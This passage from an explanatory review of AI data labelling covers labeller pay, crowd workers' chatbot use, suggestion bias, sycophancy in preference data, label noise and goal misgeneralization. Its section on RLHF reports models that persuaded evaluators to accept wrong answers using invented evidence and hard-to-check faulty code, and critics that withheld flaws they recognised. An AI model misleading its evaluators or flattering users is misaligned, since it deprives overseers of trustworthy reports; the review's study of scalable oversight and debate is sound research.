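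This affects how to interpret agreement rates. If labellers lose pay or standing when they disagree with the client, they may agree with each other because they have all learned to predict the client's view. Where Gonzalo's own opinion differed from the client's, it would be recorded as an error or not at all.

*Where does AI come from?* (2025) reports that clients and platforms use the perceived poor quality of Venezuelan labels to exclude some workers and pay others less. Lack of schooling is unlikely to explain that perception. More than half of the 283 Venezuelan platform workers surveyed for *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had a university degree, often in engineering or computing.

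### What a label costs

Suppose a developer needs photographs of skin labelled for a particular disease, and each photograph takes one minute to label. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid online workers $1.25 for a five-minute survey, or 25 cents a minute. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a dermatologist can make up to $250 an hour, or about $4.17 a minute, through Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to train AI models. At those rates, one expert label can cost as much as about 17 crowd labels.

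To compare the results, assume that the dermatologist is right 95% of the time and each crowd worker 80% of the time. The developer could buy one expert label per photograph, or take the majority of five crowd labels. She could also get the five crowd labels first and send the dermatologist only the photographs on which they split three to two.

| Plan | Cost | Wrong labels if all mistakes are independent | Wrong labels if a tenth of the photographs mislead every crowd worker |
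|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | $41,700 | 500 | 500 |
| Five crowd workers | $12,500 | 579 | 1,521 |
| Five crowd workers, with an expert for close votes | $22,100–23,200 | 195 | 1,176 |

If mistakes are independent, the mixed plan is more accurate than the dermatologist alone and costs little more than half as much. But if the crowd workers all mislabel certain photographs in the same way, the vote on those photographs is never close, so the dermatologist never sees them. The developer can't choose sensibly between the plans without knowing which kind of mistake her labellers make. She can find out cheaply by having the dermatologist label a few hundred randomly chosen photographs, including ones on which the crowd was unanimous.

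The accuracies are invented, and the costs leave out platform fees, training and the time spent writing instructions. The expert's rate is also the top of an advertised range. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* gives $110 an hour as the bottom of Mercor's range for doctors, and the expert plan would cost about $18,300 at that rate.

The expert's 95% may not mean anything when the labels are about values. A dermatologist can say whether a chatbot's reply about a mole is medically correct, but she has no special authority on whether the reply to a frightened patient should be blunt or gentle.

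### Crowd workers who ask a chatbot

The budget is based on people producing the labels, but workers paid a fixed sum per task can earn more by finishing sooner, and a chatbot can help them do that. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a program to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from older ones written by people, and compared its results with a record of what the workers had typed and pasted. They estimated that a language model had produced between 15 and 21 of the 46 summaries (33–46%), depending on the program's confidence threshold.

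Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task a month later on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. About a third of 168 summaries appeared to come from a language model. In a second round with 720 workers, the researchers directly asked some of them not to use one and showed them the abstract as an image, which is harder to copy. The estimated rate was 15.9% in this group, compared with 27.6% among workers who got neither the request nor the image. However, people who wrote their own summaries after a direct request included fewer of the essential keywords.

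The suspected machine summaries contained more of those keywords than the human ones, so an ordinary quality check would have favoured them. They were also much more alike. Dawid and Skene's method of estimating who is reliable might have favoured them too, because workers who paste in answers from the same chatbot tend to agree with each other.

Summarising is close to a worst case for workers using language models, since it is slow for people and easy for a model. Later figures vary widely. In 2025, Xu and Malkin gave the same short survey to about 50 people on each of two platforms. They flagged under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk for suspected language model use, but could not confirm which answers a model had written.

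Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) had better evidence in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users who also worked on Prolific with records of 712,930 pieces of work from December 2022 to February 2026. The workers had used ChatGPT on 1% of these, and the rate did not rise over the period. Although 68% of the workers had used it on this work at least once, 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted work.

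The true rate could be higher, because three-quarters of these people also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. It could also be lower for Prolific as a whole, which includes people who rarely use ChatGPT. Either way, the result suggests that most answers on Prolific still come from people, though it doesn't extend to Mechanical Turk.

AI-assisted work averages 1%, which would do little harm if spread evenly across projects, but a few workers do most of it. A project with five labellers might therefore have none, or might get a fifth of its labels from a chatbot. Developers collecting preference labels have particular reason to check, because about 55% of the assisted submissions used ChatGPT for something subjective or personal, such as an attitude or a preference. About half involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer, which Prolific's optional detector does not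 check because it examines only open-ended text. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the assisted work, including all 60 cases in which Sehgal and colleagues could confirm that the instructions had banned AI.

### From crowd workers to specialists

As language models improved, their developers began to need labels that few crowd workers could supply. Mint reports that Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025 and that its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. It has looked for lawyers, astronomers, bankers and poets to review and criticise what models write. Dagens PS describes specialists who invent clinical cases, legal questions or mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, and then correct its answer.

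This work often produces a task and a way of marking it. Mercor's job advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and "evaluation materials" for training language models. Such materials can include a rubric, which lists the points a good reply should cover and the marks for each. A person or another model can then use the rubric to grade any number of replies.

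Most pay figures come from companies trying to recruit. Mercor reports that it pays an average of $111 an hour, that AI trainers generally average $31, and that simple tasks pay $12 to $25. Dagens PS also cites a Finnish broadcaster's report that another company advertised €26 an hour or more, while workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, which has its own interest in the trade, found advertised rates for law, medicine and finance ranging from $24 on one platform to $300 on another. These figures show that some developers will pay a lot for scarce knowledge, but not what a typical labeller earns or whether the labels are better.

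A specialist's wrong answer in a grader can also do more damage than a wrong label on a photograph, because it affects every attempt the model makes at that question rather than a single training example. Asking specialists for questions that the model gets wrong raises the share of such mistakes in the final set, as happened with the hard image tests that Guo examined, and that share grows as models improve. A second specialist's check therefore becomes more valuable over time, but people able to do it become harder to find.

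Higher pay hasn't stopped some contractors from using chatbots either. Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to criticise AI, and a spokeswoman told Mint that some had been caught doing so. Independent research on this newer kind of work is only beginning. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) takes up Sambasivan and colleagues' question with practitioners who also deal with machine-made labels and models used as judges.

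### Who labels values, and on whose instructions

The people whose judgements shape a chatbot include hourly contractors, specialists such as those who work through Mercor, and ordinary users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users get no instructions, so a thumbs-up can mean that a reply was correct, kind or flattering. Contractors' instructions can settle a question of value before labelling begins.

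*The Data-Production Dispositif* describes a task in which workers compared two lists of search suggestions and said which was better, in effect producing preference labels. Workers on another search task were told to consider only the dominant meaning of an ambiguous query unless they had a compelling reason to do otherwise. The example was "apple", which in the United States might mean the computer brand, the fruit or the music company. The rule is sensible for a search engine, but a similar rule for a chatbot's advice would remove minority needs from the labels, even if the labellers came from the minority.

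Developers have disclosed some details about their labellers. OpenAI described how it screened those who worked on InstructGPT and roughly where they lived, and Anthropic explained in 2022 what it looked for when choosing its own. But commercial secrecy limits what outsiders can learn. Both companies that Miceli and colleagues visited required confidentiality agreements, and one client would not let the researchers publish its labels for damaged cars because it considered the labels a strategic advantage. Mercor's advertisement identifies the client only as "a leading AI lab".

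Miceli and colleagues want companies that order datasets to record whose product the labels are for, who chose the categories, who settled disagreements and who decided whether a label was correct. For preference labels, these records would help outsiders distinguish the labellers' own values from those a client told them to apply.

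## Experiments on labellers: wording, effort and outcomes they cannot check

Miceli and colleagues watched labellers follow a client's instructions, but they could not see what labels the same items would have received under different instructions. An experiment can show this by having people label the same items under different conditions.

### Four ways to label the same day

Some recognition systems use a wristwatch's movements to tell whether the wearer is walking, cycling or cooking. Few people can identify an activity from a graph of acceleration, so the wearer usually has to supply the labels. In *A Matter of Annotation*, Hoelzemann and Van Laerhoven (2023) had 11 people wear a smartwatch for 14 days and label every activity that lasted more than ten minutes. Participants pressed a button on the watch at the start and end of each activity, timed it with the phone app Strava, and wrote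 a diary from memory in the evening. In the second week they also marked their activities on a graph of the day's recording, using the diary as a reminder.

The researchers then trained a separate program for each person and method, for six of the participants. They used the F1 score, which combines how many of a program's detections are right with how many of the labelled activities it finds. These are the results for the second week:

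| Method | Labels missing or incomplete | Average F1 score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Button on the watch | 49% | 86.8 |
| Phone app | 57% | 90.1 |
| Diary from memory | 8% | 82.1 |
| Diary with graph | 8% | 89.0 |

People forgot to press the button, and some refused to use the app because of privacy concerns. Participants nearly always filled in the diary, but they rounded times to the nearest five or ten minutes, so a stretch labelled "walking" might include several minutes of sitting.

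The scores are weaker evidence than the missing labels. The researchers counted all unlabelled time as "no activity", and they seem to have trained and tested each program on labels made by the same method. If somebody forgot to record a walk, a program that missed it would be scored as correct. The app's score of 90.1 therefore doesn't show that the program trained on its labels would find the most walks.

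The graph seems to have helped people who already knew how to read such data. One participant without that experience apparently misread it, and that person's program scored 86 with the graph and 94 with the diary alone. Participants also chose their own names for activities, and nobody had told them whether sitting at a desk counted as one. Two labelled long stretches "desk work", while the others, who also worked in offices, left their desk hours blank.

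### Labels suggested by a model

Volkov and colleagues worried that showing labellers a model's suggestions might nudge them towards its answers. *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (2023) measured this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Labellers who were not shown the suggested category chose it 73.77% of the time, and those who were shown it chose it 78.64% of the time. Showing the suggestion therefore changed roughly one in five of the labels that would otherwise have gone to another category. A statistical correction removed nearly half of the effect.

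The effect can be much larger when the right answer is a matter of interpretation. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccines. Five people read each excerpt and chose from 20 labels, such as "basing decisions on data". A label counted if at least three chose it. When people worked alone, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When other people saw GPT-4's suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them.

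Part of this jump probably comes from the voting, which reduces independent mistakes but magnifies an influence that all the voters share. For example, if a suggestion raises each person's chance of choosing a label from 45% to 70%, the chance that at least three out of five choose it rises from 41% to 84%.

The suggestions also made the labels look better on the usual checks. All five people agreed with GPT-4's suggestions 8% of the time when they labelled without help, and 38% of the time when the interface had already highlighted the suggested labels. When the majority's labels were treated as correct, GPT-4's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 out of 1, although the model was the same. An analyst would have reached a different conclusion about the conversations, because "basing decisions on data" appeared 4 times in the unassisted labels and 19 times in the assisted ones.

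Schroeder and colleagues had no independent answer key, so some of the changes may have been improvements. People who were given suggestions did about as well on simple comprehension questions as those who weren't, and they felt more confident. They were no faster, though they also had to answer an extra question about each set of suggestions.

In one experiment, people who checked suggested answers missed some kinds of error much more often than others. For *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people looked at tables from company reports, each shown with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that had supposedly come from an AI, and said whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted several kinds of error. Participants caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or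 type of emission, but only 31% of those that broke the definitions in the instructions. They could not spot this last kind of error just by finding the same number in the table.

Beck and colleagues also varied the effort involved by making half the participants type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Neither did starting with three wrong suggestions, which one might expect to make people more suspicious.

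Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Among those who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, the sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain this. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these mistakes people would have made unaided.

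Labellers don't always accept a model's suggestions. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected many of the wrong labels that a program suggested for tweets. A developer can measure how suggestions affect her own labellers by hiding them for a random sample of items. Without such a sample, she can't tell how much of the agreement among her labellers comes from the suggestions. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of photographs of data-centre hardware, treats its estimate of the effect of label errors as rough, partly because its labellers saw suggestions from the model Qwen3.5.

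### Is the feature present, or is the rule broken?

Developers often use a recognition system to enforce a rule. For example, a social media company might train a program to detect dehumanising speech, then treat every flagged post as a violation. This assumes that people who agree on the facts and the rule will also agree on whether somebody broke it.

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption with four invented rules: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a list of dogs banned from an apartment building, and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. The researchers collected 2,000 images or pieces of text for each rule and divided Mechanical Turk workers into two groups.

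- Workers in the descriptive group said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. If a worker marked any of the three, the researchers recorded a violation.
- Workers in the normative group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. They then marked the features that justified their answer.

Twenty people in each group labelled every item. Logically, the two procedures should give the same result, but the descriptive group's answers implied more violations under all four rules. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals, but on only 3.5% of the comments. Among meals on which members of the descriptive group disagreed with each other, the two groups differed significantly on 63.3%.

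A gap of this size can reverse a label. Suppose 12 out of 20 people say that a dog is large, but only 9 out of 20 say that it breaks a rule against large dogs. A majority vote would ban the dog if people were asked the first question but admit it if they were asked the second.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the normative group labelled differently just because it knew more about the situation, since an outfit may seem more revealing if you imagine it in an office. The researchers told a third group about the setting but not the rule, and its labels still differed from the normative group's. Asking about "compliance" instead of "violation" made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the features before the verdict.

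They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm somebody. If wrongly accusing the owner and missing a violation are equally bad, a worker should answer "yes" whenever she is more than 50% sure that the dog is large. If a wrong accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation, she should answer "yes" only when she is more than 75% sure. This would explain the direction of the gap, but the experiment did not test it directly.

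The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against new labels from the normative group. The classifiers trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and more often reported violations where the normative group saw none. The loss of accuracy was similar to that from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the training data. For online comments, changing from descriptive to normative labels improved a small language model's accuracy by 5.54%, while keeping the descriptive labels and using a larger model improved accuracy by 2.12%.

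The programs trained on normative labels had an advantage because they were also tested against normative labels. The result shows that one kind of label is a poor substitute for the other, but it does not show that the normative group's verdicts were right. The verdicts also had no consequences for real tenants or their dogs. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that these verdicts are the proper target for a system meant to reproduce human judgement, though they acknowledge that workers recruited elsewhere might have judged differently.

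This also matters for labels of value, because developers can ask for them in both ways. They can ask whether a reply contains an insult or leaves out a warning and compute a score from the answers, as many rubrics do, or they can ask which reply is better. Soares's labellers could describe an outcome (whether anyone is in pain, whether everyone consented) and leave the programmers to calculate its rating, or they could rate it themselves.

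The experiment suggests that a rating built from descriptive answers may not match the one people would give directly, even when the rule has only three conditions and everybody can read it, and nobody has a complete rule for calculating the value of an outcome. Collecting more labels won't remove the difference, because it is systematic. Descriptive questions still have an advantage, since *Safe RLHF* found that labellers tend to agree more when they judge one quality at a time. The developer has to choose which question to ask, and that choice affects what the system learns to value.

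### Ranking outcomes in groups

Asking people for judgements one pair at a time is slow. In *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022) let a person judge many states of a simulated robot at once. The screen shows each state as a dot, with similar states close together, and the user can point at a dot to see a picture of that state. The user draws loops around groups of similar states and ranks the groups from worst to best. Ranking 5 groups of 20 states gives 10 comparisons between groups, and each of these gives 400 comparisons between individual states, for a total of 4,000.

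In one task, this method needed 1,330 seconds of labelling to match the best result from single comparisons, which had taken 3,345 seconds. In another, it needed 1,800 seconds instead of 12,489. Most of these runs used simulated labellers, which the researchers had checked against real people on two simple tasks. The method also makes mistakes less independent, because if a labeller puts a bad state in a good group, the error affects every comparison between that state and the other groups.

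### Confident and agreeable replies

The way a chatbot reply is written can affect what labellers think of its content. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of workers to rate replies for overall quality and another to look for ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

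The researchers then gave language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and had workers check the replies for errors. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 replies themselves for each type of error. The workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for the authoritative replies. The workers reported more factual errors in cautious replies than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious replies. More assertive replies got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68.

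Changing the tone also changed the content, since cautious replies tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers therefore needed their own count of the errors, though they knew what they were testing and don't claim to be unbiased. Their comparison is still good evidence that a confident tone hides errors from labellers. They also found that Llama 2, a model trained by reinforcement learning on preference labels, was more assertive than other models whose replies got similar quality scores. They call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

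Workers also let their general impression of a reply affect their answers to specific questions about it. As a check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a reply that belonged to a different request. Workers marked it as irrelevant but also rated it as less factually accurate, although the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. Answers to separate questions about accuracy, relevance and so on may therefore be less independent than a developer expects.

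Labellers may also favour replies that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed Anthropic's published helpfulness comparisons. It estimated how well features of the replies, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, predicted the labellers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. Truthful replies also had an advantage, so a model trained on these labels would have conflicting incentives whenever the user was wrong.

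A reply that agrees with a correct user is not flattery, however. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, therefore looked at whether the user's claim was valid as well as how far each reply agreed with it. They compared three sets of preference labels:

| Labels | Preferred reply agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred reply agreed less |
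|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was modest overall and often appeared when the user was right. It varied most across datasets when the user made an invalid moral or personal claim. In these cases, the more agreeable reply led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment.

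These differences may reflect whom the developers asked, and how. Chatbot Arena's voters are members of the public who compare replies to their own messages, much like the ChatGPT users whose thumbs-up ratings contributed to the GPT-4o update. Anthropic's workers chose as if they had written the requests, while Community Alignment's participants were recruited in five countries for a study of differences in values. But the three groups also judged different conversations, and nobody assigned people to the groups at random. A language model graded how agreeable the replies were, matching people's verdicts on about 92% of test examples, and two other models found the same overall direction.

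Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple claim that labellers teach models to flatter. They point out, though, that labellers can prefer agreement for good reasons and a model can still learn the wrong thing from their labels. Suppose users are right in 80% of conversations, each comparison has one reply that agrees and one that doesn't, and labellers always choose the accurate one. The agreeable reply wins 80% of the time, so a reward model could learn agreement as a spurious cue even though the labellers never rewarded flattery.

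### When the labeller can't see what happened

A labeller who has time to look up a fact can resist a confident tone, but looking things up may not help her if the output hides what happened. In work by Christiano and colleagues, a simulated robot arm stopped in front of its target and seemed to have reached it. According to OpenAI's account, the researchers used a simple fix, adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. This worked because somebody had noticed the illusion and could see what information the labellers lacked.

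Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same problem in text. Evaluators had between three and ten minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, or each program written to solve a set problem. The researchers knew which were correct, so they could count the evaluators' mistakes. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which used rewards meant to reflect human approval.

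The trained models convinced evaluators more often but were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 points for the programs. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read or passed the few tests an evaluator was likely to try.

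Nobody had instructed the models to mislead. If an evaluator can't distinguish a correct answer from a persuasive wrong one, both earn the same reward, as the theory of partly observed outcomes predicts. The size of the effect depends on the time limit, and people with an hour for each program would presumably catch more errors. But developers who need hundreds of thousands of labels can't pay for an hour of work on each, and a more capable model can produce work that takes longer to check.

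### Help from critics and debaters

When labellers cannot check an outcome, one response is to train a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor and hope that it does better than its labels. Another is to help the labeller. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (OpenAI, 2022) tested this by having a language model point out possible flaws in summaries. People who saw its criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The model did not always mention the flaws it could recognise, so labellers could not assume that a summary was sound because it drew no criticism.

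*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), also from OpenAI, applied the idea to computer code. Evaluators preferred the model's criticisms to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors. The model also caught more bugs than the reviewers did, but it reported some that did not exist, which could lead a labeller to reject good code. Reviewers working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, with fewer false alarms.

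A single critic may be wrong or misleading, so other researchers have used debate, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. In early experiments, Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people written arguments for and against possible answers to hard reading questions. The arguments did not make people's answers more accurate, even with a round of replies.

Later experiments had more success with judges who could not read the passage. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human debaters could read the passage and quote from it. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of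 the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the passage nor a debate.

Debate could help these judges because the debaters could see a text that the judges could not, and a system could confirm that the debaters' quotations were real. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on a wider range of questions, with weaker language models in place of human judges. Debate again did better than a single adviser. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, it helped on questions about a hidden text, but results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

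A wrong argument can also be too long to refute briefly. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater could build an argument from many steps, one of them false, so that the honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but could not say which step failed. The judge then had no small claim to check that would settle the debate.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) comes closer to the disputes people would face when labelling values. People judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI advisers than after advice from one. But these claims still had factual answers, which allowed the researchers to measure accuracy.

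Labellers can't use a quotation or a test to settle whether a chatbot was too blunt with a frightened patient. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, labellers readily adopted a model's suggestions on questions of interpretation, and they may adopt a critic's opinions in the same way. If a developer gives every labeller the same critic, their labels may agree more closely because they reflect the critic's values.

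## Experiments on training: what defective, weaker or machine-made labels do

Experiments on labellers show how labels change with the question, the screen or the adviser, but not how much those changes affect a system trained on the labels. To measure that effect, researchers damage or replace a known share of the labels, train a system on the result, and test it against answers they trust.

### Networks that store random labels

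In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with one drawn at random, so nothing in a photograph helped to predict its label. The networks still learned the labels, and several finished training with no errors. On new photographs they were right about 10% of the time, the same as guessing. One of these networks scored 86% on new photographs when it was trained on the real labels. On ImageNet, a network reproduced 95% of about a million random labels.

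When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, but they made steadily more errors on new photographs as the share of random labels rose.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A network trained on this mixture recognised 91% of new digits. On CIFAR-10, with ten random labels for each correct one, a larger network reached 85% accuracy.

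Zhang and colleagues overwrote correct labels, so more noise left fewer correct labels to learn from, whereas Rolnick and colleagues kept the number of correct labels constant and added random labels.

They also reused the same images. A random label is right one time in ten, so an image that appears 101 times has, on average, 11 labels for the right digit and 10 for each of the nine wrong ones. Since a network can't store contradictory answers to the same image, the best it can do is learn the proportions of the labels, and the right digit is slightly more common than any other. But reuse isn't the whole explanation, because a smaller experiment that put the random labels on fresh images had essentially the same results.

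Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the errors cancel during training because a network adjusts its settings using the average over a batch of examples. Random labels push the settings in many directions, while correct labels push them consistently in one. Consistent with this, larger batches made the network more robust. However, training with more random labels also required more correct ones. Reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty.

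The length of training also matters. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) notes that networks often learn simple patterns before they fit the noise, so a network stopped early may classify digits correctly without yet having memorized the wrong labels. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) found that networks can learn useful features even from completely random labels, as long as training includes altered copies of each picture. Only the last layers of those networks fitted the random labels.

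*Memorization in image classification* also compared networks that had perfectly memorised the same random labels, and found that they gave substantially different answers on new inputs. This is an extreme case of underdetermination, because the labels fixed the networks' answers on the training examples and almost nothing else.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that with enough data certain networks can tolerate any share of wrong labels below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of categories. With two categories the limit is 50%, as it was for Angluin and Laird's customs official. With ten it is 90%, just above the share of wrong labels in Rolnick and colleagues' most diluted set, which was about 89%. The proof assumes that the mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong categories.

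Rolnick and colleagues also tested uneven mistakes, adding 20 wrong-leaning labels for each correct one and making some wrong digits more common than others. Accuracy barely changed until the most common wrong digit was almost as frequent as the right one, and then it fell. Robustness therefore depends on whether the right answer is the most common label for each kind of example, and for the smooth snakes it was not.

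The experiment covered only part of this danger, because a wrong label could depend on which digit the image showed but not on how it was drawn. Real labellers make mistakes that depend on the drawing, such as reading a 4 with a closed top as a 9.

### A coin that was always in the same place

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The program received a reward only for reaching the coin, so the training signal contained no mistakes. But the signal fitted "get the coin" and "go to the right" equally well.

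The researchers then put the coin in random places. The program still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their program collected the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. A rule that only moved right collected it in 55.5%, so the trained program seems to have picked up most of its coins by accident.

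"Go to the right" describes only part of what the program had learned. One component chose moves and another predicted future reward, and the two learned different wrong lessons from the same correct rewards. The predictions were highest just before the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the component that chose moves carried on through it in all 114 trials.

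In another test, a program learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so the rewards give no grounds for calling this choice a mistake.

More varied examples repaired much of the damage in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels (2,000 in a set of 100,000, the size Armstrong and colleagues used) greatly improved the program's behaviour, and a larger share helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a program trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level could find coins anywhere, so the variation need not cover every case. In mazes, the program needed more variation. When Langosco and colleagues let a piece of cheese appear in a growing region around one corner, the program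 kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out why a few examples that distinguish the right goal from a wrong one may not be enough. Suppose a program is trained to reach cheese in mazes, the cheese is in the corner in all but one of 1,000 mazes, and the best possible score in each maze is 1. A program that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 points on average. If training stops once the program is within 0.001 of the best possible average, the program can still have the wrong goal.

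They propose searching for mazes where the program falls furthest short of the best possible score, rather than sampling mazes at random. A program that ignores the cheese then gets more and more mazes with cheese in the wrong place. In theory, this keeps the program from learning the wrong goal. In their experiments, existing versions of the method did better than random sampling but sometimes failed.

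Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that their proof assumes developers can train on cases that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, and that the reward in those cases is reliable. A maze easily meets both conditions. With labelled outcomes, such cases would include Soares's imitation people and the SmartVault's fake camera image, but people may not think of the imitation people or recognise that the camera image is fake.

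Armstrong and colleagues tested a method that needs only one answer from a person. It compares unlabelled test levels with the training levels and constructs two candidate goals that both fit the old rewards. A person sees an example of each and chooses the right one. After further training on the chosen goal, the program collected the coin in 71.7% of levels. A version that received no answer and pursued the average of the two goals collected it in 65.4%.

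This is close to what Soares meant by ambiguity identification, but the evidence for the method is thin. Two of the five researchers, including Armstrong, worked for the company that owns it. The team tested it on only one game, with two obvious candidates, and the person could see at a glance which was right. Even so, the program missed more than a quarter of the coins.

### Flipping preference labels

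In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in a known share of the comparisons in four public preference datasets, then trained reward models of several sizes on them. With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy on held-out comparisons.

The lower end of that range is worse than it sounds, because random guessing is right half the time. If a reward model originally predicted 70% of choices correctly, guessing would keep 71% of its accuracy. Public preference data also contain errors before any labels are flipped. If 20% of the labels are already wrong, flipping 30% at random brings the share of wrong labels to 38%.

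Flipping labels affected the reward models' confidence more than their rankings. Suppose people choose reply A over B 90% of the time, which the Bradley-Terry formula represents as a score gap of about 2.2. After 30% of the labels are flipped, A wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the comparisons, and the gap shrinks to about 0.66. A still ranks first, so an accuracy test shows no change. When Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the models' predicted probabilities did move towards 50%. A system that trains on these scores would get a weaker signal.

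Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how wrong labels affect the trained system. To know which labels were right, they treated the labels from a large reward model as correct. They corrupted a chosen share of these labels and trained a smaller language model on the result. They then used the reward model to judge how often the trained model's output beat that of the same model before this training.

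When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels reduced this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase reduced it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly on balance with 45% wrong labels, but did harm with 50%. The theory of random errors predicts a curve of this shape, because the useful signal is proportional to 1 − 2e, where e is the share of wrong labels. Going from 0% to 10% wrong labels therefore removes a fifth of the signal, while going from 40% to 50% removes all that is left.

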